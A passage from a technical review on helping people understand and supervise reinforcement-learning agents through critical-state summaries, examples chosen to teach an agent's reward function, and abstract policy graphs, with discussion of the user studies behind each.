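The user also has to remember what she saw and generalize from it correctly. In their driving study, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of each policy, grouped the 1,000 most critical states into ten clusters, and showed the most critical state from each. One of the other 990 states may not remind her of any of the ten, and she will then take over unnecessarily. The clusters were based on the neural network's internal features, so states in the same cluster may not look alike to a person.

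The second case requires the car to act well in unseen states that resemble the approved ones, but a car that brakes for a pedestrian at noon might not brake for one at dusk. In the third case, the lack of a strong preference shows only that the car's policy doesn't treat the choice as important, and the car may still act correctly.

Taking over also helps only if the person acts better than the robot would. *Q-OIL* (2026) recorded eight people who were familiar with operating robots remotely as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. There is also little time to take over on the road. A car about to hit a pedestrian has no safe way to wait for a person to take control, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a robot needs one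 if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin.

### The Pong study

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to each kind of error, using Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They asked 72 people recruited online which of six game situations were critical. Participants agreed on two, in which the ball had almost reached the agent's paddle.

The researchers then divided them into six groups. Five groups each saw a different set of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, two contained a false positive (one of them mild), and one showed a wrong action. The sixth group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. Finally, everyone said in which of the six situations they would take control.

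People who saw a wrong action trusted the agent significantly less than those who saw the correct set, and they were less willing to use it and more likely to think it needed help. Neither false positives nor false negatives significantly lowered these ratings. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

Participants mostly took control in the two critical situations, as the first case of the argument predicts. Almost half of those who had seen the correct set took over in a critical situation, although they had watched the agent act correctly in similar ones. People who had seen false positives or false negatives took over somewhat more often, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.11$).

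These results are weakest on false negatives, where the argument most needs support. Viewers can see a wrong action on the screen, but a false negative is missing from the set, so they have to think of it themselves. With only about 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it gives little reason to expect people to notice what a summary leaves out, even when that is one of only two important situations in a very simple game.

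### The driving study

The second study used policies that the researchers had trained. Each policy drove a simulated car along a highway, passing slower cars. The car could only steer, so some crashes were unavoidable. One policy, trained for 10,000 iterations, crashed once every 700 steps on average. The other, trained for 3,000, crashed once every 640. These rates are close, but the weaker policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the stronger one could handle.

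The study split sixty people into three groups. One group saw ten critical states for each policy and what the car did in them. Another saw one minute of continuous driving, and the third saw the car's actions in random states. Everyone judged both policies, then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of which were critical. The weaker policy failed in at least two of these.

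| What people saw | Did they take control significantly more from the weaker policy? |
|---|---|
| Ten critical states | Yes ($p = 0.001$) |
| One minute of driving | No |
| Random states | No |

People also tended to give the stronger policy higher trust ratings after seeing critical states, but the difference was not significant. The only rating that differed significantly between the policies was agreement with their critical states, which was higher for the stronger policy. Two of the weaker policy's ten critical states were visible false positives, and its scenes were simpler on average.

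Critical states helped people tell apart two policies with nearly the same crash rate, but it is less clear that they helped people choose the right moment to take over. The significance test combined all seven critical situations, including ones that the weaker policy could handle, so people may have become more wary of that policy in every situation. Those who saw critical states were also more willing than the other groups to leave either policy in control. Participants also rated still scenes rather than deciding when to take over a moving car.

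Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that people should not trust it, because it will probably fail in situations unlike those in its training, but they did not test this.

### When a takeover is worth it

Studies of explanations for reinforcement learning rarely measure whether people make better decisions, according to Moll and Dorsch (2025), in *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning*. An exception is Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*. In their model, a person can take control for $h$ steps at a cost $c$. If she can do so only once, taking over is worthwhile when

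$$V_{\text{person}, h}(s) - V_{\text{agent}}(s) > c$$

The first term is the expected total reward if she acts for $h$ steps and then hands control back. The second is the expected total if the agent carries on alone.

A state's criticality doesn't measure how much the driver gains by taking over. State B is highly critical, but if she and the car would both brake, each term is 5 and she gains nothing. If the car is about to take an action worth −20, she gains 25. She needs to know where the car will do worse than she would, and she can't infer that from high stakes alone.

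Menkes and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that drove well in three of four lanes but either only accelerated or only slowed down in the leftmost lane. They showed 160 people a summary of five episodes, then pairs of paused scenes, and asked in which scene of each pair they would take control. Some people saw a summary from which a computer model could predict the car's actions well, and others saw one that led to poor predictions. The first group chose significantly better ($p = 0.02$) and more often recognized that the car needed help in the left lane. This is direct evidence that a good summary can improve takeover decisions. But the study did not include critical states, and a fault confined to one lane is easier to learn than one that depends on a rare mix of traffic and weather.

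### Later detectors of critical states

Scores like these can be wrong. To provide a way to check them, *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines true criticality as the reward an agent would be expected to lose if it acted at random for $n$ steps before returning to its policy. A program can estimate this by replaying the same moment many times in a simulator. With $n = 1$, true criticality equals best-minus-average, as long as the agent takes the best action and its Q-values are correct.

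Criticality, the value of the agent's action minus the average value of acting at random, can be negative when the agent is about to make a mistake. If the car in state B takes the action worth −20, acting at random would be better, at −15.5 on average, so the criticality is −4.5. Grushin and colleagues recognize this problem and rely on a score that is faster to compute. This score is similar to best-minus-worst and may stay high because the agent has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. They convert it into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent could take in a row before its expected loss would probably exceed a limit set by the user.

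Grushin and colleagues tested the method on two agents that played Beamrider, a shooting game. For one agent, 47% of deaths came right after a moment when the fast score was in its top 5%, compared with only 22% for the other. Someone who watched only those moments might have prevented some of these deaths, but would have had almost no time to react. They left a user study to future work.

*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, and compared several measures of how critical a state is on a robot picking up a hammer. The gap between the best and average Q-values missed the moment when the gripper lines up with the handle, when a small error can make the robot drop the hammer later. It missed this because the average includes all possible actions, even wild ones that the robot would never take. Ciftci and colleagues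 instead train a second program to cause failure by slightly changing the robot's actions, and they score each state by how much harm the program can do there.

When robots practiced states that scored high on the new measure more often, their average success rate on four simulated tasks was 61.5%, compared with 46.0% using best-minus-average and 48.5% when all states counted equally. This is good evidence that the new measure finds states where precision matters, but the researchers tested it on robot training, not on people supervising a robot.

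Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, call a state safety-critical when the agent's chosen action has a high estimated risk of breaking a safety rule, whether or not a better action is available. They added these risk estimates to graphs of an agent's policy and asked 270 participants what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. For agents without a safety mechanism, participants answered 60.37% of the questions correctly both with and without the risk estimates. For agents with a safety mechanism, the estimates raised accuracy from 73.7% to 77.4%.

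An agent can also ask for help, so the person doesn't have to remember a set of scenes. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot learned to send alerts mostly when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help. Users trusted simpler alerts with a fixed trigger slightly more, probably because these matched visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping.

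Such a robot could still fail to request help in states that it wrongly treats as harmless. ThriftyDAgger, a method described in *Physical AI*, partly addresses this by requesting help in unfamiliar states as well as risky ones. It treats a state as unfamiliar when several versions of the policy produce conflicting actions. However, its risk estimate covers only task failure, so the estimate could be low even when the robot is about to injure a bystander while completing its task.

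## Teaching the agent's objective through chosen examples

A driver who has seen ten of her car's critical states may soon meet a situation that resembles none of them. If she understood the car's objective, she could work out what it would do there. Huang and colleagues based their 2017 method for communicating a robot's objectives on this idea. The driver needs only a rough sense of the trade-offs in the car's reward function, such as how much time the car will give up to stay clear of other vehicles.

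People often infer each other's values from behavior. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a manager who sees a new worker arrive on time every day and concludes that the worker values punctuality and will also be on time for other work events. Inferring a reward function from observed behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. Usually a computer does this by watching a person, but here the computer knows the reward function and chooses the behavior from which a person will infer it.

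Machine teaching means choosing examples from which a modeled learner will infer the right answer. It requires a user model, which is an assumption about how a person generalizes from examples. HIGHLIGHTS has no user model and leaves viewers to generalize on their own.

### A viewer who updates her beliefs

Huang and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$R_\theta = \theta^\top \phi = \theta_1 \phi_1 + \theta_2 \phi_2 + \cdots$$

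The features $\phi$ might include closeness to other cars and distance from the goal, and the weights $\theta$ set how much each one counts. The car's true weights are $\theta^*$. Adding up the discounted features along a trajectory $\xi$ gives $\phi(\xi)$, so the trajectory's total reward is $\theta^\top \phi(\xi)$. In an environment $E$, which here means one particular traffic situation, a car with weights $\theta$ drives the trajectory with the highest total:

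$$\xi_E^{\theta} = \arg\max_{\xi} \; \theta^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The viewer starts with a belief $P(\theta)$ about the weights. After watching the car in $n$ environments, she updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

Here $\xi_i$ is what the car did in environment $i$, and $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$ is how likely she thinks this behavior would be if the car had weights $\theta$. The program looks for the environment that would most increase her belief in $\theta^*$, adds it to the summary and repeats the search. It stops after ten examples, or sooner if no further example would help.

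The simplest user model assumes exact inference. The viewer eliminates every candidate $\theta$ for which the car's behavior was not optimal and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

Suppose a car's reward has only two features, delay and close merges. The car loses 1 point for each second of delay and 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for each close merge. The viewer considers these four penalties equally likely, and the true one is 4. The table shows what a car with each penalty would do in three situations. In the second and third, it can either merge closely in front of another vehicle without delay or wait and merge behind it.

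| Cost of a close merge | Empty road | Waiting takes 3 seconds | Waiting takes 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps its lane | merges in front | merges in front |
| 2 | keeps its lane | merges in front | merges in front |
| 4 (true) | keeps its lane | merges behind | merges in front |
| 8 | keeps its lane | merges behind | merges behind |

The empty road rules out nothing, so the viewer still gives the true cost a probability of 1/4. In the 3-second merge, the car merges behind, which rules out half of the candidate costs and raises the probability of the true cost to 1/2. The 6-second merge would rule out only the cost of 8 and raise the probability to 1/3, so the program shows the 3-second merge first. It then adds the 6-second merge, which leaves 4 as the only possible cost.

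### The smallest set of examples

Real weights can take any value, so an example doesn't eliminate candidates one at a time but sets a limit. The 3-second merge shows that a close merge costs at least 3 points, and the 6-second merge shows that it costs at most 6. With more features, each limit has the form

$$\theta^\top \left( \mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)} \right) \ge 0$$

where $a$ is the action the agent took in state $s$ and $b$ is an alternative. The vector $\mu^{(s,a)}$ contains the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes $a$ and then follows its policy. Multiplying it by the weights gives the Q-value of $a$, so the inequality means that $a$ is at least as good as $b$.

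*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) uses these limits to choose examples. Its program draws many random weight vectors and counts how many satisfy every limit so far. It then adds the demonstration that would leave the fewest. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent can reach its goal by a short route over dark squares, which carry a higher penalty, or by a long route over light ones. The program starts the demonstration where the total penalties of the two routes are nearly equal, because the agent's choice of the long route there narrows the possible weights most.

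Cakmak and Lopes tested the chosen demonstrations on a program that learned by inverse reinforcement learning. To do equally well with demonstrations that started from random squares, the program needed about 16 times as many on two tasks and 8 times as many on two others.

However, this method can stop too early. Suppose an agent considers two actions equally good and demonstrates both. The two limits then combine into an equation, and the weights that satisfy it have zero volume, just as a line has zero area. The program concludes that no uncertainty is left, even though very different rewards may still fit. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid measuring volume. They start from the policy's behavioral equivalence class, the set of all weights for which the policy is optimal:

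$$\mathrm{BEC}(\pi) = \{\, \theta \mid \pi \text{ is optimal for } R_\theta \,\}$$

Many rewards always produce the same policy, since doubling every weight, for instance, doesn't change which actions are best. Brown and Niekum therefore aim to teach the learner any reward that produces the agent's policy, rather than the agent's exact reward. Two such rewards could still lead to different behavior in an environment where they haven't been compared.

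The Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT) algorithm computes the limits that define the set and discards the redundant ones. It then looks for the fewest demonstrations that establish all the remaining limits, which is a set cover problem. Solving this problem exactly can take far too long, so SCOT repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most limits not yet covered.

Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random gridworlds with eight features. With ten million random samples, the older method took almost three hours per gridworld. It chose about 8 state-action pairs on average, and the learner picked a wrong action in 18.6% of states. SCOT took about one second and chose about 17 pairs, and the learner picked a wrong action in 0.7% of states. Here too, the learner was a program that did the necessary calculations perfectly.

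### Viewers who can't calculate exactly

When Huang and colleagues assumed exact inference in their driving simulator, their program chose a single example, a traffic situation in which every other candidate car would have driven at least slightly differently. A person watching the screen probably can't detect such a slight difference, although a computer can.

Huang and colleagues therefore considered viewers who tolerate some distance $d$ between what the car did and what a car with weights $\theta$ would have done. A deterministic viewer eliminates $\theta$ if the distance is above a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise keeps it. A probabilistic viewer never eliminates a candidate but finds it less likely as the distance grows:

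$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto e^{-\lambda d}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how quickly her belief falls. The researchers tried three ways to measure the distance:

- Reward distance is the reward that a car with weights $\theta$ would lose, by its own standards, if it drove the observed trajectory instead of its best one.
- Euclidean distance is the average distance between the states of the two trajectories at each moment.
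- Strategy distance is zero if both trajectories follow the same broad strategy, such as merging in front, and infinite if they don't.

In the 3-second merge, a car with a merging cost of 2 would lose 2 points by merging in front and 3 by waiting, so the reward distance is 1. For a cost of 1, the distance is 2. A deterministic viewer with $\tau = 1.5$ would rule out the cost of 1 but not the cost of 2. A probabilistic viewer with $\lambda = 1$ would give the four costs probabilities of about 5%, 15%, 40% and 40%. A viewer using strategy distance would rule out both costs 1 and 2, because merging in front is a different strategy from merging behind. But she would learn nothing from the size of the gap the car left when merging behind, which Euclidean distance takes into account.

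The driving study used a simulated highway with three lanes, one other vehicle and a reward with five features. Participants watched the examples the program had chosen under one of the user models. Then, for each of six new situations, they picked the car's trajectory from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people and excluded 30 who failed an attention check.

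The deterministic model with Euclidean distance performed best, significantly better than exact inference ($p = 0.025$). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference, even though they led to more examples. Because the researchers picked the best of five models after seeing the results, this comparison probably overstates its advantage. In a follow-up, they showed other people eight random traffic situations. The best model still had a higher average score, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.23$).

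Participants did well when they had seen the car use the strategy a test situation called for. If they had seen the car merge in front but never behind, they did worse on tests where it merged behind than if they had seen neither. They seem to have assumed the car would always merge in front. Huang and colleagues therefore changed the program so that, once new examples barely increased the viewer's belief in the true weights, it added examples of any strategies it had not yet shown.

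With this change, the best model did significantly better than random situations, but only barely ($p = 0.049$) and without correction for multiple comparisons. Random situations that covered every strategy were not significantly better than ordinary random ones ($p = 0.159$). Covering the strategies and choosing informative examples may therefore both matter, but the evidence is weak.

The result also casts doubt on the user model, under which someone who had inferred the car's trade-offs from a merge in front should sometimes predict a merge behind. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may first guess which strategy the car will use and then consider the details, or may learn the policy directly without inferring an objective.

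### Viewers who imitate

In imitation learning, a learner predicts the agent's action from its actions in similar states, without asking what the agent wants. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared summaries for imitators with summaries for viewers who infer the reward. In both cases, they look for a set $T$ of $k$ state-action pairs from which a learner of type $M$ would best reconstruct the agent's policy:

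$$\max_{T} \; \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $\hat{\pi}(T, M)$ is the learner's reconstruction and $\rho$ measures how similar they are. For reward inference, the researchers used a version of SCOT. For imitation, their program repeatedly added the state whose action would most reduce the learner's errors on all the other states. (Finding the fewest examples for an imitator can also be a set cover problem, as *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) shows for one kind of learner.)

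The two kinds of summary differ because an imitator needs examples spread over the kinds of states it will meet, while a learner that infers rewards can get more from a few decisions between closely matched actions. In tests on a gridworld, Pac-Man and a model of HIV treatment, simulated learners usually reconstructed the policy best from a summary made for their own type.

Lage and colleagues then gave summaries to 147 people. In the gridworld, the agent moved between colored tiles with different rewards. In the HIV task, the agent saw six blood measurements and decided which of two drugs to give, if any. The researchers disguised the medical names so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each person predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares their accuracy with that of the two computer learners on the same states.

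| Task | Summary made for | Computer imitator | Computer that infers the reward | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | reward inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Gridworld | imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Gridworld | reward inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described imitating, for example by looking for similar blood levels in the summary. Only one person described inferring what the treatment was for. People did significantly better with the imitation summary, as the simulations would suggest. But that summary also had a simpler format, with separate states instead of short sequences. Everyone in a group also saw the same summary, so the user model may not explain the whole difference.

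In the gridworld, 27% described inferring a reward and 15% described imitating, while the other answers were too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference. People who described inferring a reward got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described imitating. Inferring a reward may not have caused the better results, because people who had understood the agent would also have found it easier to describe its goal.

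A summary made for the wrong user model can leave out what the viewer needs. Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate more in unfamiliar domains. This would be a problem for teaching objectives, since people most need to learn about unfamiliar agents.

### From easy examples to hard ones

In their 2021 studies, Lee and colleagues tested whether examples that are more informative for an ideal learner also teach people better. They used small gridworlds, including one with a delivery robot that avoids mud if the detour is short enough. In the first study, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations per gridworld and then predicted the robot's path in new ones. Those who saw the examples SCOT chose, which were the most informative by its measure, got 61% right, compared with 65% for the medium-information group and 67% for the low-information group. The differences were not significant,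 but participants rated the SCOT examples as the least informative.

SCOT's examples are close to the point where the agent would change its decision, so people may have had too much to work out at once. In a second study, with 108 people, Lee and colleagues tried scaffolding, which means supporting learners at first, for example by starting with easier problems. They ordered five demonstrations from easy to hard, but this worked no better than the reverse order. On the hardest questions, people who saw only highly informative examples did better (46%) than those who started with easy ones (34%).

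Visually simpler demonstrations helped people more. People got 45% of the hardest questions right when the demonstrations had little irrelevant mud and changed little from one to the next, compared with 31% when the researchers deliberately made them cluttered and dissimilar. An ordinary set of demonstrations would probably lead to a score between the two.

Lee and colleagues suspected that their measure of informativeness was part of the problem because it ignored what the viewer already expected. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a robot that loses 1 point for each step and 3 for mud. The viewer first sees it take a detour of two extra steps around some mud, and learns that mud is at least as bad as two steps. She may now think that the robot will take almost any detour to avoid mud. The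 next scene should therefore offer a detour of four extra steps. She expects the robot to go around, but it drives through the mud, which shows her that mud is no worse than four steps.

SCOT would not capture what this scene teaches because it compares the robot's path only with paths that start with one different action and then follow the robot's policy again. Such a path might begin to avoid the mud and then go through it anyway, which a sensible viewer would not expect. The 2022 program instead samples reward weights that the viewer might believe after the examples so far. It works out the path the viewer would expect under each sample, then picks the demonstration that would rule out the most remaining weights.

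A study with 212 people found no overall improvement from examples chosen to contradict people's expectations. Those who saw these examples did better on hard questions (44% against 37%) but worse on easy ones (83% against 90%), and they reported more mental effort. Lee and colleagues think the first few examples may have been too surprising.

A fixed series of examples can't adapt when a viewer misunderstands one of them. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) therefore adds tests. After the examples about mud, the viewer has to trace the robot's path in a new gridworld. If she gets it wrong, the program shows the correct path, gives her a simpler example on the same point and tests her again until she succeeds. The program also keeps many guesses about the weights she has in mind. After each example or answer, it rates the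 guesses that fit as more likely and uses them to choose what comes next.

Lee and colleagues compared three groups of 68 people. They measured regret, the reward that the robot would lose if it followed the participant's predicted path instead of its own. Average regret was 0.24 with the full method, 43% lower than the 0.42 with demonstrations alone. Most of the gain came from the harder of two tasks. The third group, which got tests and corrections but no further help, had an average regret of 0.29, not significantly different from either of the other groups. The groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the full method did not simply show people more material. But the full method combined several changes, so the study can't separate the benefit of modeling each viewer's beliefs from the benefit of practicing until the answer is right.

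In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried another classroom technique, asking participants to explain and correct a wrong path. It produced no significant improvement over ordinary tests, either immediately or a day later, though only 39 people took part and 30 returned for the second test. Of the 25 participants who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and only two mostly imitated. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robot better. Lee and colleagues saw a similar preference in 2021 but warned that their tutorials might have encouraged it by telling people which features affected the reward.

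### When knowing the objective isn't enough

Outside such studies, people may not know which features matter. Suppose the car in the merging example has an extra penalty for driving close to trucks, and the vehicle beside it is a truck. A viewer who doesn't know this will conclude that the car avoids all close merges, and will be surprised when it cuts in front of a small car. Even clear instructions may not prevent such errors. Lage and colleagues told participants that the gridworld agent responded only to tile color, but some still thought it was heading for the center of the screen.

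The viewer also has to assume that the agent pursues its objective well. If the car whose true merging cost is 4 mistakenly waits in the 6-second merge, a viewer who reasons exactly will rule out 4. If she has also seen the 3-second merge, she will conclude that the cost is 8 and expect too much caution from then on. Brown and Niekum's guarantee for SCOT holds only if the demonstrations contain no errors. A viewer who allows for mistakes would be less easily misled, but many faults have nothing to do with trade-offs. For example, Menkes and colleagues used a simulated car that drove badly only in the leftmost lane, which no sensible balance of speed and safety explains. Teaching the car's intended objective would lead people to expect good driving in that lane.

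Some objectives are hard to express in terms of things a viewer can see. In a talk on *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues express Pac-Man's reward with pellets and ghosts but put question marks where the reward for HIV treatment should be. The HIV agent had a reward, but people could not easily recognize it in six bars on a chart. A robot that learned by copying demonstrations may have no reward function.

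Even when the reward is simple, the program needs to know it. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* points out that both Cakmak and Lopes's method and SCOT assume a teacher who knows the target reward and how the learner learns. Developers know the reward they used in training, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else. Examples chosen to teach the intended reward could then mislead people about the agent.

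Finally, a viewer who has inferred or been told the right reward must still work out which behavior would maximize it. In the 2021 studies by Lee and colleagues, no group got more than half of the hardest questions right on average, although the five demonstrations in the second study contained all the information an exact learner would have needed.

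## Abstract policy graphs: merging states the agent treats alike

A driver who has watched clips of her car braking for a pedestrian and merging behind a truck may still not know what usually leads to these moments or what the car does afterwards. Milani and colleagues raise this objection to summaries of important states in their survey. In a complex environment, the selected moments can be so far apart in time that viewers can't tell how they connect. Topin and Veloso, who co-wrote the survey, had already proposed an alternative in 2019, the abstract policy graph, which shows how situations follow one another.

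### What the graph contains

Each node is an abstract state, a set of original states that count as one. It has a single action, which the agent takes in all of those states. The edges leaving the node give the probability of each node that could come next. Topin and Veloso want two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ to share a node if the agent would behave in about the same way from then on, whichever of the two it started in:

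$$\Pr(a_t = a \mid s_0 = s_1) \approx \Pr(a_t = a \mid s_0 = s_2) \quad \text{for all actions } a \text{ and all steps } t$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state and $a_t$ is the action taken $t$ steps later. Two states can have the same next action and still belong in different nodes. For example, a car that is about to take an exit and a car that will drive past it may both be going straight now, but only the first will soon turn off.

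The graph is a Markov chain, so the probability of each next node depends only on the current node. If the environment is deterministic and all the states in each node meet the condition, every node leads to exactly one other, and following the edges gives the agent's exact sequence of actions. In a random environment, states that meet the condition can still differ in where they lead, so the probabilities on the edges are averages over the states in each node.

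Researchers had long merged states for another purpose, to give an agent a smaller version of its task to learn in. This smaller version, called an abstract decision process, keeps several possible actions in each merged state, along with their rewards, because the agent still has to choose among them. An abstract policy graph contains no choices or rewards. Topin and Veloso build it after training, and it describes only what one particular agent does. A driver can't use the graph to find out what would happen if the car braked instead of merging, because it has no edges for actions the agent wouldn't take.

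Learning methods that merge states differ in what they preserve. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five schemes. One preserves the immediate results of every action, and another preserves only the best action in each state. Topin and Veloso's procedure is closest to a scheme that preserves the best action and its value, but it uses the action the agent takes, whether or not that action is best.

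Merging states can also destroy information about what happens next. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a small example in which two actions lead from a starting state to two different middle states, each of which leads to a different state. Once the middle states are merged into one node, predicting where the next action leads requires knowing which action came before. The merged process is therefore no longer a Markov chain, and any probabilities on its edges are only approximations. The same can happen in a policy graph.

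### How APG Gen builds a graph

Checking the condition on future actions directly would require working out everything the agent might do from every state. Topin and Veloso's algorithm, APG Gen, instead assumes that the agent treats two states alike if it takes the same action in both and its expected total reward from each is about the same. A trained agent usually comes with an estimate of this expected reward, the value $V_\pi(s)$.

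APG Gen also needs a sample of transitions, each recording a state, the agent's action and the next state. The transitions can come from training. Finally, it needs a description of each state in binary features, which are either 0 or 1, such as whether there is a car in the next lane. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It discards every transition in which the current policy would have acted differently, since training records include moves that the agent has given up.
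2. It groups the remaining transitions by action.
3. In each group, it computes how important each feature is to the value.
4. It finds the feature with the greatest importance in any group. If this exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, it splits that group in two, according to whether the feature is 0 or 1.
5. It computes the importances again in the two new groups and returns to step 4. When no importance exceeds the threshold, the groups become the nodes.
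6. It counts transitions. If 30 of the 100 transitions in one node lead to another, the edge between them gets a probability of 30%. An extra node stands for the end of the task.

The importance measure in step 3 comes from Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*. For a binary feature $f$ in a group $c$, it is

$$I_f(c) = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\, p_1}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of the states in which the feature is 0 and 1, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the group that these states make up. APG Gen ignores the sign. A feature has no importance if the average value is the same either way, or if it never varies within the group. Splitting on a feature therefore reduces its importance to zero in both halves.

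The algorithm is fairly fast. Each split fixes one more feature, so a transition can go through at most $|F|$ splits, where $|F|$ is the number of features. After each split, the algorithm checks all $|F|$ features of that transition again, so the worst-case running time for $N$ transitions is proportional to $|F|^2 N$.

### Making item 1

Topin and Veloso describe a production task small enough to work through by hand. The agent has to make item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 requires item 4, which requires nothing. Item 2 can also be made from items 3 and 4 but has no use. Making an item uses up its ingredients, and the agent can hold only one of each item. It loses 1 point for every action except the one that finishes item 1, and future rewards count in full ($\gamma = 1$).

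An agent that starts with nothing should make item 4, turn it into item 3, make another item 4 and then make item 1. There are 16 possible combinations of items, but the task is over in the eight that include item 1. The other eight are listed below, as four digits that show whether the agent has items 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Useful items held | States | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0000, 0100 | make item 4 | −3 |
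| item 4 | 0001, 0101 | make item 3 | −2 |
| item 3 | 0010, 0110 | make item 4 | −1 |
| items 3 and 4 | 0011, 0111 | make item 1 | 0 |

The two states in each row differ only in item 2, which changes neither the agent's actions nor the value. The ideal graph therefore has one node for each of the four rows, plus one for the end of the task.

Suppose the sample contains one transition from each of the eight states. APG Gen first groups them by action. The groups that make item 3 and item 1 have two states each, with equal values, so no feature in them has any importance. The group that makes item 4 has four states, from the first and third rows. Item 2 has no importance there either, since the average value is −2 with or without it. But without item 3 the average is −3, and with it the average is −1. Half of the states have item 3, so its importance is

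$$(-3 - (-1)) \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = -1$$

Topin and Veloso use a threshold of 1 for this kind of task, and their algorithm splits a group only if the importance exceeds the threshold. The importance here is exactly 1 in magnitude, so all four states stay together. Two of them lead to making item 3 and two to making item 1, so the node gets two edges, each with a probability of 50%.

This branch is false because the agent's next action is always determined. After making its first item 4, it will make item 3, but the graph shows an even chance that it will go straight to item 1, for which it doesn't yet have the ingredients. The graph also contains a loop, since making item 3 leads back to making item 4. The edges imply that an agent about to make item 4 has a one-in-four chance of needing six or more actions to finish, but it never needs more than four. Topin and Veloso suggest using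 the graph to check an agent's behavior for loops, but here people would find a loop that the agent's behavior doesn't contain.

With a threshold of 0.9, APG Gen splits the group by whether the agent has item 3. The eight states become four nodes, and the graph is a simple chain with a probability of 100% on every edge:

make item 4 → make item 3 → make item 4 → make item 1 → finished

### Why the threshold was too high

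Topin and Veloso based the threshold on the loss from a mistake, setting it to the smallest gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. This gap is 1 here because a wasted action loses 1 point. They describe a feature's importance as the expected change in value when the feature switches from 0 to 1. Under that description, a threshold of 1 would separate states whose values differ by more than 1.

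But the formula multiplies the change by $\sqrt{p_0 p_1}$, which is at most 0.5. As Zien and colleagues explain, the result is the change in value over one standard deviation of the feature, not over the full step from 0 to 1. For example, item 3 changes the value by 2 but has an importance of 1. A threshold meant to separate states whose values differ by more than 1 should therefore be at most 0.5.

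Halving the threshold is not enough to separate states by a rare feature. Suppose a car's graph has a node for keeping its lane, and the road is icy in 1% of that node's transitions. If the car's expected total reward is 10 points lower on ice, the importance of ice is $10 \times \sqrt{0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.995$. A threshold of 1 would leave the icy states in the same node as the dry ones. The node's edges would then almost entirely describe driving on dry roads, even though the car's value function gives icy and dry states clearly different values. A lower threshold would separate the icy states, but it would also split other groups over small differences in value and make the graph larger.

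### Reading off features and future actions

APG Gen splits groups one feature at a time, so it can record the features it used, which distinguish a node from others with the same action. In the four-node graph, the state 0110 belongs to a node that APG Gen created by splitting on item 3. If the agent lost item 3, it would still make item 4 next, but it would move to a different node and then make item 3. If it lost item 2, its node and its actions would stay the same.

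Topin and Veloso write that the agent ignores changes in all the other features. This is true only as long as the action stays the same, because the algorithm groups states by action before it splits any group. The group of states in which the agent makes item 1 never splits, so the algorithm records no features for it. Yet if the agent in 0011 lost item 4, it would have to make another before making item 1. One can find such features by looking for values that all the states in a node share, in this case having items 3 and 4. But with a small sample, some shared values may be coincidences.

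Such descriptions let a person check the agent's behavior against what she knows about the task. Topin and Veloso give an example graph for a task with eight items. One node contains all the states in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and the agent's action there is to make item 1. Items 2 and 3 are exactly the ingredients for item 1, so the agent is acting sensibly.

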